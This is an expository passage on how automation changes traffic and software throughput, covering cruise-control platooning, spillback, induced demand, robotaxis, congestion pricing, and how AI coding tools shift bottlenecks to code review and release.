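Smith and colleagues then drove the three cars on a public road in Arcadia, near Los Angeles, where eight junctions along 2.45 kilometres broadcast the state of their lights. The platoon started as soon as the light changed, and its cars crossed closer together than the human drivers around them, but Smith and colleagues report no throughput figure for this drive.

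The drive exposed a difficulty with longer platoons. The software did not let the platoon split, so the leader had to calculate whether the last car would clear the junction before the green ended. If it wouldn't, all three cars stopped. A platoon of fifteen would often have to brake at a green light, wasting the green time that platooning is supposed to save. Smith and colleagues expect that long platoons may need to split.

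### The Arcadia figures

The US Department of Transportation's *California study finds cooperative adaptive cruise control reduced headways* (2018) reports that cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) in Arcadia cut headways from 2.05 seconds to 0.80 and raised the flow from 1,400 to 3,000 vehicles an hour. The result reads like a measurement on a Californian street.

The place and the numbers match a computer study, Askari, Farias and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Adaptive and Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Throughput*, where 2.05 and 0.80 seconds are assumptions. They are the reaction times that the researchers gave to human drivers and to CACC cars, and they work as time gaps, not headways. Each human-driven car also takes up 9 metres and each CACC car 8. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the headways are therefore:

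human drivers: 2.05 + 9/20 = 2.5 seconds, or 1,440 vehicles an hour

CACC: 0.80 + 8/20 = 1.2 seconds, or 3,000 vehicles an hour

The doubling follows from the gaps the researchers chose. The starting value is also somewhat low. A flow of 3,000 is 58% higher than the manual's 1,900.

The table lists the flows per lane for an hour of continuous green.

| Source | Without platooning | With platooning | Where the figures come from |
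|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in Santa Clarita | 1,272 | No test | Measured, five human drivers |
| Lioris and colleagues | 1,900 | 4,800 | Calculated from an assumed headway |
| Askari and colleagues, Arcadia | 1,440 | 3,000 | Calculated from assumed time gaps |
| Smith and colleagues, simulation | 2,150 | 4,336 | Simulated; automated cars in both cases |
| Smith and colleagues, test track | 2,731 | 4,463 | Estimated from measurements of three automated cars, without a real junction |

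Askari and colleagues simulated traffic in Arcadia on a 6.4-kilometre road with 13 traffic lights. With CACC in 75% of the cars, the average trip took 550 seconds instead of 653, a saving of 16%. Drivers without the system saved 11% because they spent less time in queues. These savings are useful, but much smaller than the doubling of flow might suggest. They also measure only delay, because the same number of cars went through in every run.

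### When the next street is full

The same study shows how a queue further down the road can hold back a faster junction. The researchers placed a second light, which stayed red, 300 metres beyond the first. With human drivers, the number of cars crossing in the first minute of green fell from 23 to 21, because cars slowed down for the red light and the braking spread back to the first junction.

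If all the cars had CACC, 50 could cross in a minute, but each takes up 8 metres, so only 37 fit on the 300-metre street. Human drivers don't reach this limit, because at most 24 cross in a minute and the street holds 33.

In the earlier study, Askari and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation of North Bethesda, Maryland. CACC cars formed platoons at a junction where the queue never cleared, and with three quarters of the cars equipped, average travel times on two routes fell by 10% and 18%. But the platoons overfilled the next street and created a new bottleneck, which offset part of the gain. Letting cars platoon at two more junctions on the routes saved almost no time, because those junctions could already handle their traffic. At one of them, the platoons filled the street beyond and blocked drivers trying to turn left into it from a side road. The researchers concluded that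 cars should form platoons only on the way into a bottleneck.

City blocks are often much shorter than 300 metres. A lane on a 100-metre block holds 13 standing cars if each takes up 7.5 metres. Thirteen cars need 26 seconds to cross the junction before the block and fill the lane at headways of 2 seconds, or about 10 seconds at headways of 0.8 seconds. If the light at the far end is still red when the lane fills, no more cars can enter during the rest of the first light's green, however quickly they could start.

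Traffic engineers call it spillback when a queue grows until it blocks the junction behind it. Spillback delays drivers who aren't heading for the full street. For example, a driver going straight on may be stuck behind one waiting to turn right into it. Fewer cars then get through the junction than its lights allow, and queues form on the streets that lead to it.

In the worst case, the queues join up in a ring. For example, the four streets around a block may all be full, with the first car in each waiting to turn into the next. Each is waiting for a space that will open only when the first car in the next street moves, so none can move. Engineers call this gridlock. A network can also approach gridlock gradually, with fewer cars finishing their trips each minute as more cars enter. This decline resembles the capacity drop on a motorway but can be far more severe.

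### How much room a standing car takes

When cars stand further apart, fewer fit on a block and spillback starts sooner. At 10 metres per car, the 100-metre block holds 10 cars instead of 13. Most researchers studying ACC have looked at how closely cars follow when moving, and those who studied Arcadia and North Bethesda simply assumed that automated cars would also stop closer together than human drivers do.

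For *ACC, Queue Storage, and Worrisome News for Cities*, Lapardhaja, Doig Godier and colleagues (2024) drove petrol Toyota Corollas in Florida and an electric Hyundai Ioniq 5 in California behind lead cars that slowed from open-road speeds to various lower speeds or a full stop. They took 1,264 measurements of spacing and headway, all from periods when the leader and follower were moving at about the same speed or standing still.

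A standing Corolla took up 9.4 metres of road at its shortest following setting, 10.3 at the medium one and 11.4 at the longest. For human drivers, the researchers used 7.2 metres, the widest spacing they could find in earlier literature, so the comparison favours ACC. The ACC cars also generally left more room than human drivers do at the same low speed.

At its extra-long setting, the Hyundai unexpectedly stopped with only about 7.5 metres per car, almost as tightly as human drivers, while at its shortest setting it took up about 10.3 metres. Lapardhaja and colleagues attribute this to how the car brakes. With a long gap, the Hyundai could slow down gently, using its motor as a brake, and in one recorded stop it kept rolling for 6.3 seconds after its leader had stopped. At the short setting, it stopped 0.9 seconds after the leader and stayed where it was. The shortest setting therefore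 lets the most cars through a junction but also makes the longest queue at the next one.

### Simulated rush hours in two cities

To measure how much the extra length matters, Lapardhaja and colleagues simulated a morning rush hour on two square grids of streets. One had 210 metres between junctions and was loosely based on downtown Los Angeles, and the other had 170 metres and was based on Midtown Manhattan. Each grid had 20 streets in each direction, with two lanes each way, and every light ran on a 90-second cycle. They adjusted the number of trips until congestion matched Google Maps estimates for the real cities, which were much higher for Manhattan.

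They then replaced some of the human-driven cars with ACC cars in three future scenarios. In the nearest, half of all cars have ACC, and half of those are electric. In the two more distant ones, 80% and 90% of all cars are electric and have ACC. About half the drivers choose the short following distance, as people did in the Californian trial described earlier, and every driver with ACC uses it all the time.

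The measure was vehicle-hours, the total time that all cars spend on their trips, including any wait to enter the network. On the Los Angeles grid, vehicle-hours rose by 12% in the near future. In the distant futures they were about the same as today, because electric cars pulled away faster and ACC cars left the lights at shorter headways, which roughly offset the longer queues. On the Manhattan grid, vehicle-hours rose by up to 87%. Lapardhaja had reported both increases in his 2023 dissertation.

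Throughput fell as vehicle-hours rose. On the Los Angeles grid, the number of cars finishing their trips each minute began to fall after about an hour, when about 14,000 cars were on the streets. On the Manhattan grid it fell sooner, and the higher capacity of each light no longer helped because the cars had no room to move forward.

Further runs on the Manhattan grid separate the effect of standing distance from that of discharge rate.

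| Cars on the Manhattan grid | Change in vehicle-hours from today |
|---|---|
| All electric with ACC, shortest setting | +94% |
| 80% electric with ACC, mixed settings | +87% |
| 90% electric with ACC, mixed settings | +46% |
| All electric with ACC, extra-long setting | +14% |
| 90% electric with ACC, standing as close as human drivers | −39% |

The first row has the highest discharge rate at the lights and the worst traffic. In the fourth row, fewer cars pass the lights per hour of green, but the queues are shorter and far less time is lost.

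Lapardhaja and colleagues regard their forecasts as lower bounds, which seems too strong. Many of their assumptions do favour ACC. The number of trips stays fixed, although easier driving might encourage more. The modelled streets have no short turning lanes, which would fill up first, and traffic stops entering after 80 minutes, which ends the jam early. But the assumption that everyone leaves ACC on in city traffic raises the forecasts, and some carmakers advise against using it there. People who faced an 87% rise would also travel at other times, and the city would probably change its signals.

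The results also rest on one model each of petrol and electric car. The Manhattan grid was already so congested that a modest loss of queue space could push it towards gridlock, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The direction of the effect is easier to trust, at least for cities with short blocks and heavy traffic.

### Closer spacing at a standstill

Lapardhaja and colleagues propose that carmakers adjust ACC so that cars stop as close together as human drivers do, whatever following distance the driver has chosen for the open road. The last row of the table shows the effect. For the fleet with 90% electric ACC cars, this one change turned a 46% rise in vehicle-hours into a 39% fall. In this simulation, faster starts deliver a good part of their expected gain once the next block has room for the cars.

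The change looks technically easy. The Hyundai already stops close to the car ahead at its longer settings, and keeping a gap of two or three metres between standing cars doesn't require quick reactions. Moving up to the car in front at walking pace is a little riskier, and Lapardhaja and colleagues expect carmakers to worry about rear-end collisions, liability and customer comfort. Banning ACC in heavy city traffic would also keep queues compact, but a ban would be hard to enforce and unpopular with drivers who had paid for the system.

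As with cars that damp traffic waves, carmakers have little reason to act on their own, because the benefit goes mostly to drivers further back. Lapardhaja and colleagues want public authorities to step in. They criticise the US Department of Transportation for promoting ACC as a way to raise throughput while apparently leaving the control standards to manufacturers.

### Scoring a driving system by the traffic it produces

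Tests of self-driving software usually check whether the car reaches its destination safely, but a car can do that while holding up everyone behind it. *Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores driving software by its effect on the surrounding traffic.

The benchmark runs in CARLA, a driving simulator, on maps modelled on parts of six American cities, including Miami, Pittsburgh and Washington. Some areas have a steady stream of trips. Others have a temporary bottleneck, and the benchmark records how the queue builds up and clears. In others, a lead car brakes sharply, and the benchmark records how far the disturbance spreads. Each test runs twice, once with the software driving every car and once with it driving about 30% of them. The benchmark measures efficiency, safety, stability and estimated energy use.

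Dong and colleagues also count trips that are still waiting to enter the road network. Otherwise, a driving system that kept cars from entering could look efficient, because those cars would be missing from the average travel time. Lapardhaja and colleagues included this waiting time in their vehicle-hours.

The first tests compared systems that follow hand-written rules with systems that learned to drive from data. Their effects on traffic differed in ways that couldn't be seen from their records of completed trips. Such comparisons need care because a program that receives exact positions and speeds from the simulator has an easier job than one that has to work them out from camera images. Earlier traffic benchmarks mostly used programs that received exact data, whereas Dong and colleagues designed theirs to include programs that drive from sensors, as a real car must.

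These results all come from simulation. When the software under test drives 30% of the cars, a standard program supplied with CARLA drives nearly all the others, so the scores can't measure how human drivers would react to the tested software.

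## Extra travel when driving becomes easier

The simulations of Arcadia, Los Angeles and Manhattan kept the number of trips fixed, so any improvement in traffic benefited only people already on the road. In practice, people make more and longer trips when travel takes less time, money or effort. Transport economists call this induced demand. Similarly, scientists submit more papers when writing takes less work.

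Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner (2024) explain in *Highway traffic in Britain* that some drivers who fill a new lane have switched from other routes or gone back to the rush hour they used to avoid, so they aren't extra traffic. The extra traffic, called induced demand, comes from people who used to take the train or stay at home, drivers who now travel further, and, over the years, homes and businesses that move to make use of the road.

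### A full road with 20% more capacity

Suppose a road can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour, and exactly 4,000 arrive in each hour of a two-hour rush. Automated driving raises the capacity by 20%, to 4,800. Because the trip is easier, demand rises by 25%, to 5,000 an hour.

The flow rises by 20%, to 4,800 cars an hour, so 1,600 more cars get through in the two hours. But each hour 200 more cars arrive than can leave, so 400 are waiting by the end of the rush. The last of them waits 400 / 4,800 of an hour, or five minutes, on a road that had no queue before. If the queue also causes a capacity drop of 10%, the flow is 4,320 cars an hour, which is 8% more than at the start. The queue then reaches 1,360 cars, and the last driver waits 19 minutes.

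Throughput has risen in both versions, which is a benefit because more people make a trip they wanted to make. But journeys are no quicker.

An ordinary extra lane probably wouldn't raise demand this far, because drivers attracted by a quicker trip would give up once it became slower than before. In a 2025 talk, *Downs's Law Revisited*, the economist Alex Anas gives figures for a badly congested road. If a 1% cut in travel time attracts 0.5% more trips, then 1% more capacity raises the number of trips by 0.66% and cuts the travel time of each by 1.35%. If the same cut attracts only 0.1% more trips, the number of trips rises by 0.29% and travel time falls by 2.86%. Travel time stays the same only if an unlimited number of people are ready to drive as soon as it falls.

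Automation may have a different effect because it also makes time in the car less tiring. People who can read or sleep on the way may accept a slower trip than they would if they were driving, so demand could stay high despite the queue. Anas's models cover new roads, not automation, so they don't rule this out.

### Roads and traffic in 228 American cities

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured how much further people drive when a city has more road. They expressed this as an elasticity, the percentage rise in distance driven for each 1% rise in lane-kilometres. If the elasticity is 1, traffic grows in proportion to road space and each lane stays as busy as before.

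Their main data covered interstate highways in 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Cities with more road do have more traffic, but the traffic may be the reason for the road. Governments may build where they expect growth, or where they hope to revive a declining city. Duranton and Turner therefore estimated the elasticity in three ways:

- Comparing cities with one another, after allowing for population and geography, gave 0.86.
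- Comparing changes in road space and traffic within cities from one decade to the next gave 1.00.
- Using only the differences in road space that old maps could predict gave 1.03. The maps showed explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, railways in 1898 and a 1947 plan for the interstates.

Duranton and Turner trust the last estimate most, because modern highways often follow the old routes but nobody laying a railway in the 1890s could have foreseen car traffic a century later. The estimate depends somewhat on the choice of map. The explorers' routes alone gave 0.75, with a wide margin of error.

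They also estimated where the extra traffic came from. Residents driving more accounted for 9% to 39% of it, trucks for 19% to 29%, people moving to the city for 5% to 21%, and traffic diverted from other roads for at most 10%. Only the upper ends of these ranges add up to the whole increase. Cities with more buses did not have less traffic, presumably because other drivers replaced those who switched to the bus.

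Later studies elsewhere found similar or higher elasticities. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* reports about 1 for the 545 largest European cities, and a Japanese study found 1.24 to 1.34. If capacity gained through software has the same effect as new lanes, a 20% gain would bring roughly 20% more traffic and leave delays about the same. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, in which interstate road space grew by only about 6% a decade.

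### Whether delays really stay the same

Anas objects that Duranton and Turner analysed distance driven but not travel time. In *"Downs's Law" under the lens of theory* (2024), he works through models in which people can move house, change jobs or make more shopping trips. In every model, more capacity shortens travel times even after the extra traffic has arrived. He also says that they measured the length of roads instead of their capacity. This seems unfair, since they used lane-kilometres, which increase when a road gets wider.

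A single average may also hide differences between cities. In *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?*, Chang, Indra and Maiti (2020) reanalysed the same American data and let the elasticity vary among otherwise similar cities. They estimated it at 1.45 where traffic was unusually light, 0.92 in the middle and 0.80 where traffic was unusually heavy. New roads may therefore help the most congested cities a little. At 0.80, 10% more road brings 8% more traffic, so each lane carries about 2% less.

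Measuring speed and travel time directly would be a better test, but studies that do so disagree. Ossokina, Van Ommeren and Van Mourik (2023), in *Do highway widenings reduce congestion?*, used road detectors in the Netherlands and found substantial time savings over six years, despite strong growth in traffic. But SSTI's *Adding road capacity is fruitless, another study finds* (2023) describes work by Anupriya and others on cities including Tokyo and Toronto, in which extra capacity barely changed the average speed of the network. The results might differ because traffic can speed up on a widened motorway while slowing down on the streets it feeds.

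In Britain, Garcia-López and colleagues found that traffic grew faster than road space between 2001 and 2020, while population and jobs grew more slowly. They conclude that driving didn't become more costly and that people gained from the extra trips. However, the conclusion about cost comes from their model, and more traffic per lane normally lowers speeds.

### Chauffeurs as stand-ins for self-driving cars

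In an initial study, *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Cars*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues simulated self-driving cars by hiring chauffeurs for 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, a mix of millennials, families and retirees. The chauffeurs could run errands without the participants in the car. The researchers tracked each person's travel for a week with the chauffeur and for a week before and after. According to *Study Finds a Way to Duplicate the Effect of Self-Driving Cars* (Brasuell, 2019), the total distance driven rose by 83%.

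In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb and others (2022) repeated the test with 43 households around Sacramento, which had a chauffeur for one or two weeks. The number of trips rose by 25%, and the chauffeur was alone on 85% of the additional trips. The distance driven rose by 60%, and more than half of the increase came from trips without a passenger.

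For every 100 trips a household had made before, it made about four more with a household member on board, and the chauffeur made about 21 alone. Yet the distance driven with household members on board rose by up to 30%, so they must have taken longer trips or used the car where they had previously gone by other means. The increase was especially large in households whose members had difficulty getting around. For them, much of the extra travel is probably the main benefit of such a car.

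The 60% increase probably overstates the long-run effect. Having a chauffeur for a week or two is a novelty, and people may save up errands for it. Only a few households took part, so their extra trips did not noticeably change congestion. If half of all households had such cars and drove 60% further, household traffic would rise by 30%, about twice the 14% capacity gain that the lane formula gives for cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) in half the cars. The resulting congestion would discourage some of the extra trips, but even a much smaller response could use up the early gains in capacity.

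### Ride-hailing in San Francisco

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft made car trips easier for a whole city, and said they would reduce congestion. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, tested this in San Francisco using data from two companies' apps and measured travel times. They found that the hours drivers lost to delay on weekdays rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016. They used a model to estimate that the rise would have been 22% without ride-hailing.

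By these figures, ride-hailing caused about two thirds of the added delay. University of Kentucky's *Uber, Lyft Contributing to Congestion in Major US City* attributes half of the overall slowdown to it, based on distance driven and speed as well as delay. Both estimates depend on how well the model predicts what passengers would have done without ride-hailing. Some increase in congestion is plausible in any case, because a ride-hailing car spends much of its time on the road without a passenger.

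### Empty robotaxis

Robotaxis also travel without passengers. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, analysed the reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, files with California's regulator. From August 2023 to December 2025, its cars made 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles (139 million kilometres). They carried a passenger for about 54% of those miles. For the rest, they were driving to a pick-up, repositioning or driving around while waiting for a request.

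As the fleet grew, the empty distance per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8. The empty share of total distance also fell, from 64% to between 43% and 45%, but it has stayed in that range since mid-2025. This is little better than ordinary ride-hailing, where estimates put the empty share above 40%.

When some cars are empty, vehicles per hour is a poor measure of how many people a street serves. If 1,000 robotaxis pass in an hour and 56% have passengers, 560 private cars could carry the same people in the same groups. But the private cars would need parking, and some would circle looking for a space.

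Robotaxis also need parking. Streetsblog NYC (2026) describes a report estimating that each 1% cut in the time a robotaxi spends parked adds 1.5% to its empty driving. In California the cars are parked 58% of the time. If they were parked only 25% of the time in New York, they would add about 62,000 vehicle miles a day there, an increase Streetsblog NYC calls "not massive".

Waymo's fleet is still too small to have a noticeable effect on traffic across a whole metropolitan area. Waymo says its cars had travelled over 270 million miles (435 million kilometres) without a driver by the end of June 2026. By Duranton and Turner's figures, vehicles on the interstates of their 228 metropolitan areas covered that distance in about three hours in 2003.

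The effect could be visible on some streets in San Francisco, where the cars are concentrated. The commentator David Zipper, quoted by Streetsblog San Francisco (2026), says empty robotaxis "thicken traffic", which must be true to some extent. But the public data can't show whether a particular street has slowed down, because the companies treat most details other than monthly totals for California as confidential. The question may become easier to answer soon, since Waymo's mileage in California grew by an average of 15% a month over the period, a rate that would double it every five months.

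### Charging for road space

In the full-road example, the queue grew because 200 too many drivers, 4% of the total, arrived each hour. If a charge persuaded those 200 to travel later or by train, there would be no queue and the road would still carry 4,800 vehicles an hour. Duranton and Turner regard charging as the main remaining remedy for congestion. According to an article in Resources, even a small peak-hour charge should have a large effect if demand is as sensitive to cost as their results suggest.

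New York introduced such a charge on 5 January 2025 for Manhattan south of 60th Street. According to NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*, cars pay $9 a day at peak hours and most trucks and buses pay more. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) found that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%. In an earlier version, which compared New York with other large American cities, they estimated 15%. Speeds also rose on roads leading to the zone, which saved time for many drivers who paid nothing. Each of these drivers saved only a little time, but there were so many of them that they gained more in total than the drivers who paid.

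Newser's *Turns Out NYC's Congestion Pricing Is Working Quite Well* (2026), summarising a New York Times review of the first year, reports that daily traffic fell by 11%, or about 73,000 vehicles. NYU Tandon's *Has New York's congestion pricing reduced congestion?* puts the fall at about 80,000. A working paper that Fortune reported on in July 2026 found that ambulances inside the zone became 63 to 70 seconds, or 5% to 6%, faster.

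The charge shortened delays by keeping vehicles out, so it isn't evidence of higher flow. It may have reduced visits to the city only slightly, however, because Cook and colleagues found that it had little effect on consumer spending or the number of pedestrians.

The charge in the zone is $1.50 per ride-hailing trip and 75 cents per taxi trip. If robotaxis were also charged per trip, driving empty between passengers would not increase what they owed. A charge per mile or per minute would cover that driving too.

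### Holding cars at the ramp

Ramp meters, the signals at motorway entrances, can raise the flow of traffic as well as its speed. In 2000, Minnesota switched off about 430 of them around Minneapolis and St Paul for six weeks to test their effect. *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study* reports that motorway traffic slowed without them and fewer vehicles got through. Crashes rose by 26%, according to the US Department of Transportation. *Ramp Metering Strategies in the Twin Cities* attributes 14% higher throughput and 22% shorter travel times to the meters.

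Making drivers wait produced this gain in throughput, one of the clearest measured on a real road. The capacity drop probably explains part of the gain. In the example, a meter admitting 4,800 cars an hour would keep throughput from falling to 4,320, and the last driver would wait five minutes on the ramp instead of 19 on the motorway.

Drivers don't share the delay from ramp meters equally. A driver who waits four minutes at a meter to save two on a short trip is worse off, while a commuter who joined the motorway far upstream may save ten without stopping. Queues on the ramps can also spill back into nearby streets, and the Minnesota evaluators measured this along with the delay at the meters. Most people they surveyed thought traffic had got worse during the shutdown, and support for the meters rose.

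## Software: more code and the limits of review and release

Before anyone can use new software, somebody has to decide what it should do and write, review, test and release the code. Users then have to find and adopt the software. Developers record their work in units that researchers can count. A commit is a saved set of related edits. A pull request is a developer's request that colleagues review one or more commits and merge them into the project's shared code, which is stored in a repository. A release is a numbered version published for users.

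AI has sped up the writing stage most. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of tools. Autocomplete, on sale since 2022, suggests code as a developer types. Supervised agents, which arrived in early 2025, edit several files and run the program while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, available since May 2025, accept a task and return a finished pull request. With all three, people still choose what to build and when to release it. But AI can also review and test code, so the later stages need not stay slow.

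### A review queue near its limit

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 100 changes a week. If changes arrive at random moments and some take much longer to review than others, the simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time from submitting a change to the end of its review:

average time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

With 80 arrivals a week, a change spends an average of 1 / (100 − 80) = 0.05 weeks waiting and under review, or two hours of a 40-hour week. With 95 arrivals, it spends 0.2 weeks, a full working day. A 19% rise in arrivals therefore quadruples the average time and, by Little's law, raises the average number of changes waiting or under review from 4 to 19. At 110 arrivals the formula no longer applies, because the reviewers can't keep up. The backlog grows by 10 a week, and after ten weeks a new change has about 100 others ahead of it.

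If AI doubles the arrivals from 80 to 160 a week, the team's throughput rises by only 25%, to 100, and the backlog grows by 60 a week. The team can hire reviewers, make each review quicker, hand some reviewing to software, or merge some changes without review. Skipping review raises throughput at once, but mistakes that a reviewer would have caught reach users.

### How much faster developers work

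In the best-known experiment on AI and programming, tasks took developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports the experiment in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

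That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no effect. The true reduction was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours but a person twenty.

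METR has since tried other methods. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) reports that seven METR staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with a coding agent. The analysis covers only tasks they chose to give the agent, and METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

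Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Induced demand on roads is similar. The survey answers may also be too high. METR's staff, who know how badly the developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### A company that set out to double its output

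He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

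To isolate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer first used an AI tool. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effects of anything that influenced everyone at once, such as a holiday or pressure from the target. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and by 46% at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026.

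The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, for all developers at once. Better AI models may have caused it, for instance through shared review software, but the comparison can't show this. The study therefore estimates that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09. Two stricter statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% to 18%. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero, but the methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use.

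The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and productive people may simply use the tools more. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which may help to explain the poor results of METR's first trial, on mature projects. The company also had unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories, which made conditions there unusually favorable to AI.

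The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so these developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach the public target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that anyone reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

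Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7 times (3.1 × 21 / 39), only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so careful review per reviewer hardly sped up. Most of the company's threefold increase in volume came from changes that did not get careful human review.

The changes that did get careful review waited longer, much as the queue formula predicts. Before the increase, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

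The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, earlier ones fell slightly, which He and colleagues count as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change, so the measure misses undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Average spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

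### AI reviewers and automated tests

AI can also increase review capacity. At the company, the share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The steady revert rate is a good sign for the AI reviewers, but it doesn't establish how well they work, because the company introduced them for everyone at about the same time and so had no comparison group.

Human review of AI-written changes was also slow. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They didn't go through more rounds of revision than the others, so the delay probably came from reviewers taking longer rather than from authors redoing the work. The AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the data don't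 record.

Automated tests are fast and take little effort to run, but they check less than a reviewer does. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined changes written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check AI solutions to real programming problems. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects judged 296 AI-written changes as they would any contribution. They could reject a change because it failed at its main task, broke other code or was poorly written.

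Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, so some of the rejections reflect chance or strictness. The AI-written changes came from agents of 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may do better. Still, each change that passes the tests but falls short of a maintainer's standards adds to the maintainer's queue.

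Surveys of reviewers give similar results. Most respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written pull requests, said that they had more to review and that newcomers were submitting low-effort AI work. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 28% of respondents used AI for code review, up from 17% a year earlier. In the same survey, 29% said that reviews took longer with AI, and 24% said that they took less time. METR's first trial showed that such impressions can be far from accurate, so these percentages deserve little weight.

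### From lines of code to software in use

A merged change still has to reach users. Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and measured their output at each step from writing code to releasing it. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier. They avoided same-year comparisons because many developers were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

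The table gives the change in each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

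The effects of all three generations add up to about 180% more commits. Releases rise by about 30%, but that figure leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. Autocomplete and supervised agents alone raise commits by roughly 140%, which is still nearly five times the gain in releases.

These are averages of individual percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. Total output must therefore have grown by much less than 180%. The release figures cover only the minority of developers in the sample who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, so they leave out anyone who published their first release thanks to AI.

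People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, a program for packaging software. Busy periods might therefore explain a small part of the 109% rise for supervised agents. The estimate for autocomplete is also fairly close to the 26% that Cui and others found in randomised field experiments.

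Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with a fixed amount of human effort. With the values that fit autocomplete best, the model becomes:

gain at a stage = (0.75 × (gain at the previous stage)⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Gains here are multiples, so 228% more code is a gain of 3.28. Putting 3.28 into the formula gives 1.54 for files, and repeating the calculation for each later stage gives 1.30 for commits and eventually 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10. Even an unlimited supply of code would give 1.09 for releases. As with Amdahl's law, the stages that AI doesn't affect set the limit, and autocomplete had already almost reached it.

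The close fit is expected, because the researchers chose the values to match these results. The result for supervised agents is more informative, because their 20% increase in releases exceeded the limit. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help people with the stages after writing code, and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on more of those stages.

How quickly that happens may depend on what drives the gains. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits jumped after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, and Demirer and colleagues credit the model. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after the same release and a steady association between gains and accumulated use, although few non-users were left for comparison by then.

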